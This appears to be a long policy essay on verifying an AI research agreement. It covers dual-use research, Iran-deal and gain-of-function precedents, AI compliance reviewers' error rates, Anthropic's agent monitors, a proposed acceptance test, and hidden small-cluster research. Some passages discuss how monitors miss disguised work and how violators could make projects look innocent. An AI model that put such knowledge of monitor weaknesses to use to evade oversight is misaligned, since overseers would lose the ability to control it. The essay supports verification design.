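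The same code may serve as a test suite or as a reinforcement learning environment. Both contain tasks and a program that grades the answers, but in reinforcement learning the training software uses the grades to adjust the model's weights. Scher lists high-quality training environments among the data that states should keep from spreading, yet the authority would need much the same material to check whether models were becoming skilled at AI research.

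Run records are more helpful than code for determining whether a developer used a test suite to evaluate a model or to train it. The reviewer can list every run that used the suite and check whether the model's weights changed in response to the grades. Chip telemetry can provide a second check. However, a developer could train 20 versions of a model without the suite, test them all and keep the one with the highest score. The grades would then determine which version the developer kept without changing any weights. An agreement could limit how many versions a developer may test on a given suite, although honest safety teams also test many versions.

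**More efficient serving.** The serving routine from the earlier example, which groups queries to save 30 per cent of the chip time, would do little for ordinary training, where the software already feeds in text in full, regular batches. It would help more in reinforcement learning, where the model first writes out its attempts, because the chips do this in much the same way as they process customers' queries. If writing attempts took 80 per cent of a training programme's chip time, the routine would cut the total by 24 per cent. If it took 60 per cent, the routine would cut the total by 18 per cent. If the authority counted chip time as computing, the routine would be prohibited in the first programme and controlled in the second.

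The reviewer could trace whether the training code calls the serving routine, so a rule could permit the routine for customers and restrict its use in training. This would be much better than banning the routine, which would make every customer's query more expensive. But by using less compute per answer, the routine also lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and restricting its use in training would not affect this.

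**Safety research by AI systems.** The purpose of research is easier to document when an AI system does the work, as under Anthropic's exemption for safety work, because someone has to give the system written instructions and the transcript shows what it did. A reviewer could check that a system told to make models admit uncertainty did not look for faster training methods instead.

The by-products are harder to control. If the system tried 300 combinations of training settings, each run would also record how quickly the model learned, giving the developer a fairly detailed record of which settings work best. One possible precaution would be to seal those measurements and show the safety team only the results it asked for, plus a warning if the model had been badly damaged, but this would make it harder for the team to understand its own failures.

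### Whether safety gains come separately

These cases would matter less if most safety research had no effect on capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined a related question, whether language models with higher general capability also do better on benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety. The paper measured general capability by combining 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models.

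Two benchmarks of "alignment", meaning how well a model gives people what they want, correlated closely with general capability. MT-Bench had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with the capability score, and Chatbot Arena had one of 62.1 per cent. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The two alignment benchmarks had almost the same correlations with training compute, at 79.8 and 61.5 per cent. So a developer could raise both alignment scores by training a bigger model, without any research specifically on safety. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

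This does not show that safety research makes models more capable, because the study compared finished models, mostly of different sizes, and did not measure what any particular project contributed. It also used models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Some methods do separate safety from capability, and Ren and colleagues point to earlier work that made models more robust without necessarily raising their general capabilities.

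Their more useful finding for a reviewer is that it was difficult to tell in advance which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability. They argue that verbal arguments are an unreliable guide because plausible ones exist on both sides. A research plan consists largely of such arguments. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and an agreement could similarly require each project to report its effect on a safety measure and on a general capability score. A rising safety score alone should not count as proof that the work was permitted.

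### The Iran deal's ban on modelling bombs

Arms control has already had a dispute over research that was hard to classify. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), restricted some research as well as nuclear material. Section T of its first annex, in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), lists four activities that could help Iran develop a nuclear explosive device. They are:

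- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models to simulate such a device;
- designing, making, acquiring or using detonation systems that set off explosives at several points and are suitable for such a device;
- the same for high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment that record explosions and are suitable for developing one;
- the same for neutron sources driven by explosives, and special materials for them.

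Iran could use the detonation systems and the diagnostic equipment if the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, approved them for non-nuclear purposes and the work was open to monitoring. The deal made no such exception for computer models or neutron sources. The detonation systems had civilian uses, for example in oil exploration laboratories.

The dispute began because Section T did not specify how to verify compliance. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said "our tools are limited", according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). In other sections Iran had promised to submit declarations or give inspectors access, but he saw no such promise in Section T. Russia argued that the IAEA had no authority over Section T, while Western governments and the agency disagreed.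 Amano asked for clearer definitions of the technology the section covered.

Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, defended the arrangement. He reported that the agency thought it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with existing inspection powers, and that none of the ambiguous situations had yet come up. The agency also wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline. Blanc expected the declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought intelligence would be more reliable. He also opposed a detailed list of technical specifications, because it might in effect permit research just below the thresholds. He preferred to judge each suspicious activity in context.

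Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, a commentary by another supporter of the deal, argued that any evidence of unapproved work would be a serious breach, because nobody in Iran could use these items without the Joint Commission's permission. Requiring approval meant that inspectors would not have to prove what Iran intended. The commentary conceded that a baseline declaration would have given more confidence. Inspections under Section T were to follow evidence of illicit work, so somebody had to find that evidence first.

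The ban on computer models had no approval process, and evidence that emerged in 2024 showed how hard it was to apply. US and Israeli officials learned of modelling by Iranian scientists that could have served nuclear weapons research, but its purpose was unclear, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024). Some officials in both countries considered it a worrying signal, while others called it a "blip". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the United States privately warned Iran about the modelling, although an American official still saw no sign that Iran was doing the key work needed for a testable device.

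In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, published in September 2024, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright picked 157 papers that discussed relevant technology from several hundred recent Iranian publications. They concluded that Iran was "likely violating" the modelling ban, and described such work as easy to disguise as civilian research. The summary of their report does not compare these papers with what scientists in other countries publish on the same subjects, so it is hard to know how unusual the papers are.

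A program that models shock waves in metal can serve a mining engineer or a bomb designer, depending on the shapes and materials the user enters. Published papers often leave out those details. An AI reviewer with complete run records would have the equivalent information about an AI experiment, so it would be much better placed than the officials who had to interpret Iran's modelling from outside. Inspectors will not settle the question about that modelling under Section T of the Iran nuclear deal, because the deal has ended. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran declared itself free of its limits when it expired in October 2025, as Oelofse (2025) reported in *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*.

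### Virus research and the wording of a ban

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, and whether American limits on it cover an experiment can depend on a few words. In January 2012, scientists working on H5N1 bird flu voluntarily stopped experiments meant to reveal how the virus might spread between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that the work would make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. That pause ended in 2017.

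Applying this wording required a forecast, and scientists disagreed about what it should cover. Ordinary mice do not easily catch MERS, so some researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines and treatments. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though the purpose was to protect people. The National Institutes of Health later let several of these projects resume.

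President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on the safety of biological research used a different test. It covered work that could have significant societal consequences and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or resistant to treatment. This wording includes both failed attempts and accidental successes. An AI agreement with an effect-based rule could use the same wording to cover failed experiments, though reviewers would still need evidence of purpose to identify them. Microbiologists routinely expose bacteria to drugs to study how resistance arises, so whether the order covers such work depends largely on whether it could have significant societal consequences.

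### Ways to settle ambiguous cases

The Iranian approval process provides the best argument for registering research in advance. If teams have to register dual-use work, the reviewer can identify a violation by recognising the kind of work and checking the register, without having to prove the team's intent. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and cites American precedents in the ethics boards that review research on human subjects and in the regulation of clinical trials.

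A useful registration would be more specific than "interpretability research". Clinical researchers commonly register the main outcome they will measure before they see any results, which makes later changes easier to notice. An AI team could similarly register its measure of success, the largest run it planned and what it would do if the method sped up training. If the researcher in the earlier table had registered a promise to choose the version with the fewest false answers, the reviewer could compare that promise with the choice of version C.

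Registration would burden exploratory research, because researchers often work out a project's purpose only partway through. A team that changed direction every two weeks would file 26 amendments a year, and treating each late amendment as suspicious would encourage researchers to register vague plans. The register would also list developers' unfinished ideas, so the authority would need to guard it as carefully as their code. The authority could reasonably let small experiments begin without registration and require it only before a team repeated one at a larger scale.

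Under a controlled category, such as the one in MIRI's draft, a team may proceed with ambiguous work under monitoring, so nobody has to decide at the start whether the work is safe enough. Scher and colleagues would also place auditors from the United States and China inside selected organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Such oversight would suit a company with hundreds of staff much better than a university group of four, which might choose another subject. Scher also warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage research that the agreement doesn't restrict. If most interpretability and reward-hacking work became controlled, the research that developers need to make AI safer could be among the most affected.

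Limits on scale are simpler to enforce. An agreement could let anyone run dual-use training experiments below a certain amount of computing without justifying their purpose. But the limit would have to be very low to stop useful capabilities research, because so many of the innovations in Barnett's study came from small experiments. It would also stop safety researchers from checking whether their fixes work on large models, where some problems may first appear. It would do less harm if it applied only to training, since interpretability researchers can learn a lot from a finished model without changing its weights.

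The Research Controls division could collect binding rulings on sample cases from its answers to researchers. These would make the reviewer more consistent, because it could compare each new project with the nearest ruling. One ruling might be that a test suite is permitted until its grades affect which model a developer keeps. This is a compromise between Amano's request for clearer terms and Blanc's fear that a fixed list would show violators where to stop, because the division could still rule against a project that kept just inside an earlier case. But a ruling that prohibits a particular method also reveals that the method works. The division might have to publish only the principle and keep the details for the reviewer, which would leave honest researchers with less guidance.

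Some projects will remain undecided, so the agreement must say whether work on them can continue in the meantime. Suppose that ten projects a month are ambiguous, one of them is prohibited, and each takes 24 days to settle. If all ten teams had to stop, the nine honest teams would lose a total of 216 days of work each month, whereas letting them continue would give the violator 24 more days of prohibited work. Stopping everyone might be justified for a method that could produce a dangerous model within weeks, but would be excessive for a 6 per cent saving.

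In most cases, the best default is probably to let the team continue at its current scale but bar the method from larger training runs and other teams' code. This restriction is imperfect because researchers can still learn from small experiments, but the reviewer can check compliance from commits and run records without judging the researcher's intent.

The default also needs a deadline. Under the UN Security Council text of the Iran deal, resolving a dispute over access to an undeclared site could take up to 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the concern, the Joint Commission had up to seven more to advise, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran then had three days to comply. An AI agreement could set different deadlines for different risks, such as two days for a disputed bug fix and three weeks for a new training method. If the authority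 missed a deadline, a low-risk project could go ahead, while a high-risk one would stay on hold until the parties voted.

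## Measuring the reviewer's errors

Rules for ambiguous cases only help with the cases that an AI reviewer notices. Inspectors therefore need to know its detection rate (the share of prohibited items it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of permitted items it flags). Scher lists the reviewer's competence among the open difficulties but reports no test of it. Apparently nobody has published a test of an AI system that reads research code and decides whether an agreement allows the work, so the available figures come from related tasks.

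### The nearest evidence

In 2025 Zhengran Zeng and colleagues tested AI bug-finding with SWRBench, a set of 1,000 real changes to GitHub projects with a hand-checked record of the problems in them. The AI systems they tested did poorly, though the specialised review tools were better at finding errors in what a program does. Combining several reviews of the same change raised the F1 score by up to 44 per cent. F1 is high only if a reviewer finds most of the problems and most of its reports are right.

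The low scores are out of date, since models have become much better at coding. The larger problem with applying them here is that a bug is a mistake by the programmer's own standards, whereas code for a prohibited training method may do exactly what the programmer intended. A reviewer could therefore be very good at finding bugs but bad at spotting breaches.

PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to a compliance review because it involves checking code against a written description of research. An AI agent gets the text of a research paper and has to write code that reproduces the results. AI judges then mark the code. According to Scale's *OpenAI’s PaperBench*, the benchmark covers 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and splits the marking into 8,316 items, about 400 per paper. When OpenAI compared its best judge with human markers in 2025, the judge had an F1 score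 of 0.83.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI had worked with the papers' original authors on the marking schemes, so each judge had a specific feature to look for. A compliance reviewer would have only a clause about "new training methods". Someone could write similar schemes for an agreement's clauses, but Scale notes that writing them for PaperBench took a lot of labour and would be hard to scale up.

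A reviewer also has to rerun experiments when a developer disputes a result. CORE-Bench tests a similar skill by asking an AI system to reproduce a paper's findings from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning well-documented code is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. This shows a reviewer whether a method saves computing, but not whether the method is new.

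Evidence on novelty is less reassuring. In 2025 Joeran Beel and colleagues examined the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes research ideas, tests them and writes papers. They found that it often labelled established techniques as new, including micro-batching, a common way of splitting up the data in a training step. Under an agreement that restricts new training methods, the same mistake would put an engineer under investigation for routine work. A compliance reviewer should make fewer such mistakes, because the AI Scientist dates from 2024 and had to search the literature itself, while the reviewer would have a catalogue. Rival states would worry more about the opposite error, passing a new method because it resembles an old one, and Beel's work gives little idea of how common that would be.

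Human experts also disagree about research, which limits how accurate any reviewer can appear. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees judged quality and importance as well as novelty, and they had no written rule as specific as a good treaty clause. Two inspectors should agree more often when applying a precise definition, but they might not if the clause depends on words such as "significantly".

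### Anthropic's index of its own research

In the closest working case, Anthropic used its own models to classify its internal research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic built this prototype from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The models rated the work on a scale of automation levels (AL) from AL0 to AL5, devised by the research group Epoch AI.

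| Level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement | Under 10% for all levels below AL3 together |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large pieces of work under close human direction | Over 90% at AL3 or above |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | None |

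In February, the share at AL4 was below 1 per cent. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic has not found full autonomy in any area it measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries a risk. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures.

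The rise from February to August is more informative than either figure alone. If the models consistently rated 10 per cent of lower-level work as AI-led, the February figure would have been about 10 per cent even if AI had led nothing. It was under 1 per cent, so any constant error was small, provided that the same models rated both months in the same way. The error could still have grown, because August had far more work in which AI did nearly everything under close direction, and this is the kind most easily mistaken for AL4.

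A compliance reviewer would have to determine what the work was, whereas the index rates who led it, which is probably easier to tell from chat messages. Anthropic's staff also had little reason to mislead the models, because nothing happened to a team whose work was rated AL4. A cap on AI-led research would give them a reason. The index is therefore good evidence that a model can read and sort a company's records at scale, but poor evidence of how often it would be right when someone stood to lose from the result.

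Measuring the errors requires correct answers to compare with the ratings, and these are hard to get even with the developer's help. The speed-up estimate described earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which did not evaluate the index. Much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help competitors, so a second outside group could not recheck METR's judgement from the published report.

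Asking researchers about their own work is not a good substitute. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported from METR's assessment. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, because a person can work much faster while the company waits for something else, so nobody could infer one number from the other. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

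### Rare violations and false flags

When violations are rare, even a reviewer with low error rates can be wrong about most of the changes it flags. Suppose a developer records 20,000 code changes a week, of which 20 are prohibited. A reviewer that detects 90 per cent of prohibited changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones would flag 18 of the 20 prohibited changes and about 200 of the 19,980 permitted ones. Only 18 of its roughly 218 flags, or about one in twelve, would be correct.

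In general, if a share *p* of the changes is prohibited, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True flags a week | False flags a week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 2 | 83% |

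Raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent barely changes the share of flags that are correct, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to nearly half. The reviewer in the last row misses half the violations, but its flags are the most likely to be correct. Most classifiers produce a score, so changing the threshold for a flag can move a reviewer between these rows to some extent. A state that mainly fears being cheated will want a low threshold and a developer that mainly fears false accusations will want a high one, so the parties should agree on it before the reviewer starts work.

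The number of flags alone does little to distinguish a violating developer from an honest one. In the first row, a reviewer raises about 218 flags a week at the violating developer and 200 at an honest one of the same size. If its false alarm rate at the honest developer were 1.09 per cent instead of 1, perhaps because that developer did more unusual work, it would raise 218 there too. Nobody is likely to know the false alarm rate at a particular company that precisely.

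Someone also has to investigate the flags. At two hours each, 218 flags at a single developer would take 436 hours, or a full working week for about eleven people. Two hours may be optimistic, because inspectors from a verification authority would be reading unfamiliar code. Qualified people are already scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review has become the constraint on output at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

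Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of how a company handles such volumes. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on its most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. According to Mint, these go to additional automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

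The second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today, so even if every flag were mistaken, the false alarm rate would be about 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. That is close to the better case in the illustration. But a monitor that flagged nothing would have no false alarms, and these counts don't show how many harmful actions Anthropic's monitors missed. The monitors also look for dangerous behaviour by agents, which may be easier to recognise than a prohibited research method.

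An authority could copy the second automated stage. If another reviewer reread the 218 flags, confirmed 90 per cent of the true ones and cleared 90 per cent of the false ones, about 16 true flags and 20 false ones would remain. Inspectors would have 36 cases instead of 218, and the share that are right would rise from 8 to about 45 per cent. This works only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. If a technique is missing from the catalogue that both use, both will label it new.

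### Judging projects instead of changes

Prohibited research usually takes many changes, and the reviewer needs to flag only one of them to start an inquiry. Suppose the 20 prohibited changes in the illustration all belong to one project and the reviewer has only a 30 per cent chance of flagging each. If its errors are independent, it has about a 99.9 per cent chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.7²⁰).

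If the reviewer makes the same mistake every time, however, reviewing the other 19 changes adds nothing and the chance of detection stays at 30 per cent. The true chance will usually be between these figures. Suppose half of all prohibited projects look suspicious and the reviewer catches 55 per cent of their changes, while the other half look innocent and it catches 5 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent, but the reviewer detects nearly all of the suspicious-looking projects and only 64 per cent of the innocent-looking ones, or 82 per cent overall. A violator would try to make its project look innocent.

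The reviewer is likely to repeat its mistakes within a project, because the changes share the same code, names and notes, and the same model reads them with the same catalogue and instructions. If the researchers describe a new training method as a memory fix on the first day, that description will probably still be there on the last. But SWRBench scores rose when several reviews were combined, so AI reviewers' errors on ordinary code are at least partly independent from one review to the next. Using models from different developers would probably make the errors more independent.

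Combining the chances of detection across a project's changes also combines the chances of a false alarm. If the developer's 20,000 weekly changes form 1,000 projects of 20 changes each, and errors are independent, a 1 per cent false alarm rate per change gives each honest project an 18 per cent chance of at least one flag. About 182 honest projects would then be flagged each week along with the prohibited one, a worse ratio than one right flag in twelve.

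The authority could instead act only on projects with at least three flagged changes. If the reviewer's errors are independent from one change to the next, it would still identify the prohibited project 96 per cent of the time, even though it catches only 30 per cent of prohibited changes, and only about one honest project a week would reach three flags. But if the reviewer repeats the same error throughout a project, an honest project that it misunderstands will be flagged on all 20 changes. About ten honest projects a week would then reach three flags, and the reviewer would catch the prohibited one only 30 per cent of the time.

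Reviewing a project as a whole could be more accurate than counting flags, because the reviewer can compare the runs and notes with the code. In the earlier example, the decisive fact about the new attention mechanism was the result of its largest runs, which was in none of the 31 commits. Measuring how much this improves accuracy would require a test on whole projects, including their records.

### An acceptance test

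Before anyone relies on a reviewer, the parties could test it on projects whose correct verdicts they have already settled. The steps below are a proposed way to do this.

1. **Build the answer key.** Each side supplies projects with their code, run records and notes, and engineers from both sides decide the verdicts separately. Only projects on which they agree enter the key.
2. **Plant the examples.** The organisers mix them into ordinary records, so that neither the reviewer nor the people operating it can pick them out.
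3. **Set the pass marks.** The parties fix the required detection and false alarm rates before seeing any results.
4. **Score blind.** The scorers compare verdicts with the key without knowing whether a verdict came from the AI reviewer or a person, or which side supplied the project.
5. **Repeat the test with people.** Qualified engineers judge the same projects from the same records.

The first step is difficult because a realistic example of prohibited research may itself be prohibited research. The organisers could avoid doing prohibited research by taking a method that a developer used before the agreement, removing it from the reviewer's catalogue and checking whether the reviewer flags it as new. An unpublished method would be best, because the reviewing model may have read about a published one during training. Scale warns of the same danger for PaperBench, where future models might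 learn from published solutions and score too well.

Keeping only agreed cases makes the test easier than the real job, which includes disputed projects. The organisers can't score the reviewer's accuracy on disputed projects, but they can check its consistency by submitting the same project twice, with the files renamed and the notes rewritten the second time. A reviewer that changed its verdict would be unfit to judge such cases.

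Tests of the reviewer should also include prohibited projects that a team has disguised, and the detection rate for these should be reported separately. Rahman and Tajdari's chip-monitoring classifier did much worse on training hidden by unfamiliar tricks than on ordinary workloads. An average over disguised and undisguised projects would hide a similar drop.

The test would have to be large, mainly to measure the false alarm rate. To be 95 per cent confident that this rate is below 0.1 per cent, the organisers need about 3,000 permitted items without a single false alarm. For a rate below 1 per cent, they need about 300. Measuring the detection rate takes fewer examples. If the reviewer caught 180 of 200 planted violations, its true detection rate would probably be within about four percentage points of 90 per cent. Engineers could label thousands of single changes, but settling the verdicts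 on 3,000 whole projects would take a huge amount of work. PaperBench needed long collaboration with authors to cover 20 papers. The parties might have to accept a looser limit on false alarms for projects and rely on inspectors to clear those wrongly flagged.

Comparing the reviewer with people keeps the pass marks realistic, but the comparison has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two engineers each judge 100 projects. Each calls ten of them prohibited, and they have five of those in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who each picked ten projects at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

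κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. If human experts reached only 0.44 when applying an agreement's categories, the first remedy would be to rewrite the categories, because a better reviewer could not fix them. If the experts reached 0.9 and the AI reviewer 0.5, the problem would be the reviewer.

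A pass would not stay valid for long. The parties should repeat the test when the reviewing model, its instructions, the catalogue or the rule changes, or when researchers adopt methods unlike those in the key. CORE-Bench went from difficult to saturated in fifteen months, and the skills that help a reviewer understand code also help a developer disguise it. The result of a yearly test could therefore be badly out of date before the next one.

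The authority could watch for a decline in the reviewer's detection rate between full tests by planting a few violations every week. If it planted 20, a reviewer that catches 90 per cent of violations would find 18 in a typical week, and 14 or fewer only about once in 90 weeks. A result that low would be a good reason to suspend automatic clearances and run the full test again.

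## Research kept out of the records

Planting violations in a developer's records tests how well an AI reviewer detects them, but not whether the developer is also doing research somewhere else. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Its inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Code review also checks declared organisations, so its value depends on how much research could happen outside them.

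### What fits on a small cluster

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated this from published research. He listed 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text). For each method, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

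Of the 18 methods that took less than about 10²¹ FLOP, nine took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers can confirm that kind of improvement without training a whole model.

These 18 methods overlap only partly with the half that needed no more than 8 H100s. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop but was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Only ten to twelve of the 36 methods fit within both limits. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36, and most of the other 13 used more than 10²² FLOP, so the share that fitted on 8 H100s may be below half.

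The methods that used little compute are also mostly the older ones. All eight methods from 2024 in Barnett's table used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10²². Among methods that used a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median by 2028 would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

MIRI's draft treaty leaves 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. They could repeat the experiments behind multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's main innovations of 2024, in about nine months. Experiments for an innovation that needs the median amount of compute projected for 2028 would take them five years.

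These times may be too long or too short. Researchers at rich companies have had little reason to economise, and Barnett expects people with fewer chips to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But the papers mostly leave out failed attempts and later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, which would add to the time. If each idea took 10²¹ FLOP to test and one in twenty worked, 16 chips could test 200 ideas a year and find ten that worked.

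Inspectors would have great difficulty finding a cluster of 8 H100s from its power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 8 would draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few kitchen ovens.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A count of methods gives a minor speed-up the same weight as a major discovery. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much various methods saved in computing. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to reproduce that gain in small experiments.

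They trained a small Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much computing the model then needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the newer components and the switch from the LSTM, an older design that the Transformer replaced, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

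Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A second change, Chinchilla scaling, divided computing better between model size and training data, which cut the computing needed by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could account for.

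The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would change it a lot. The experiments leave out improvements in data, reinforcement learning and anything discovered after 2023. But if the pattern holds, most of what a hidden project could find on a few chips would be of little use by itself. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a method could look mediocre, or even harmful, in small models and still help in large ones, so the project might discard its best idea.

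The two most valuable changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, took very different amounts of compute to discover. According to Barnett, the paper that introduced the Transformer used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine whose eight chips were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Researchers with a small hidden cluster could therefore have discovered the most important method of the period. Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ FLOP. Earlier researchers had misjudged the balance between model size and data, partly because their models were too small.

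### Whether more researchers can replace chips

A hidden project with few chips might try to compensate with more researchers, or with many copies of an AI system that does research. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and research labour. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

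Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their research spending from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing.

Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so experiments become more expensive as those runs grow. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

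Neither estimate is strong evidence. The study has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

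The research organisation Forethought argues that computing is probably a weak constraint, at least at first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula for the pace of progress, Y, given computing K and research labour L:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) × K. The table applies the same formula to a hidden project with a thousandth of a company's research chips, and shows how much the project's pace depends on ρ. The company's present pace is set to 1.

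| ρ | Company's ceiling with unlimited labour and the same chips | Hidden project's ceiling, compared with the company's present pace |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | About 6 times its present pace | 0.6% |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | About 100% |

Economic studies, mostly of other industries, put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought thinks AI research is more likely to lie between −0.2 and 0, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. It also notes that the world can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs than it could a decade ago, yet progress has apparently not slowed. Forethought puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software without extra chips at 10 to 40 per cent, and describes its conclusions as rough.

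The table assumes that the hidden project has unlimited labour. No real project has that, and AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on. Forethought also warns that nobody has tested the formula for cases where labour grows by many orders of magnitude and chips don't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of research for a given AI model. On that assumption, a project with a thousandth of the company's chips would move at about 3 per cent of the company's pace.

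*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as people and training chips, roughly the situation a hidden project would face. It estimates that, for this to happen, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The recent figure is about 9 per cent but rising, and the paper calls the calculation tentative.

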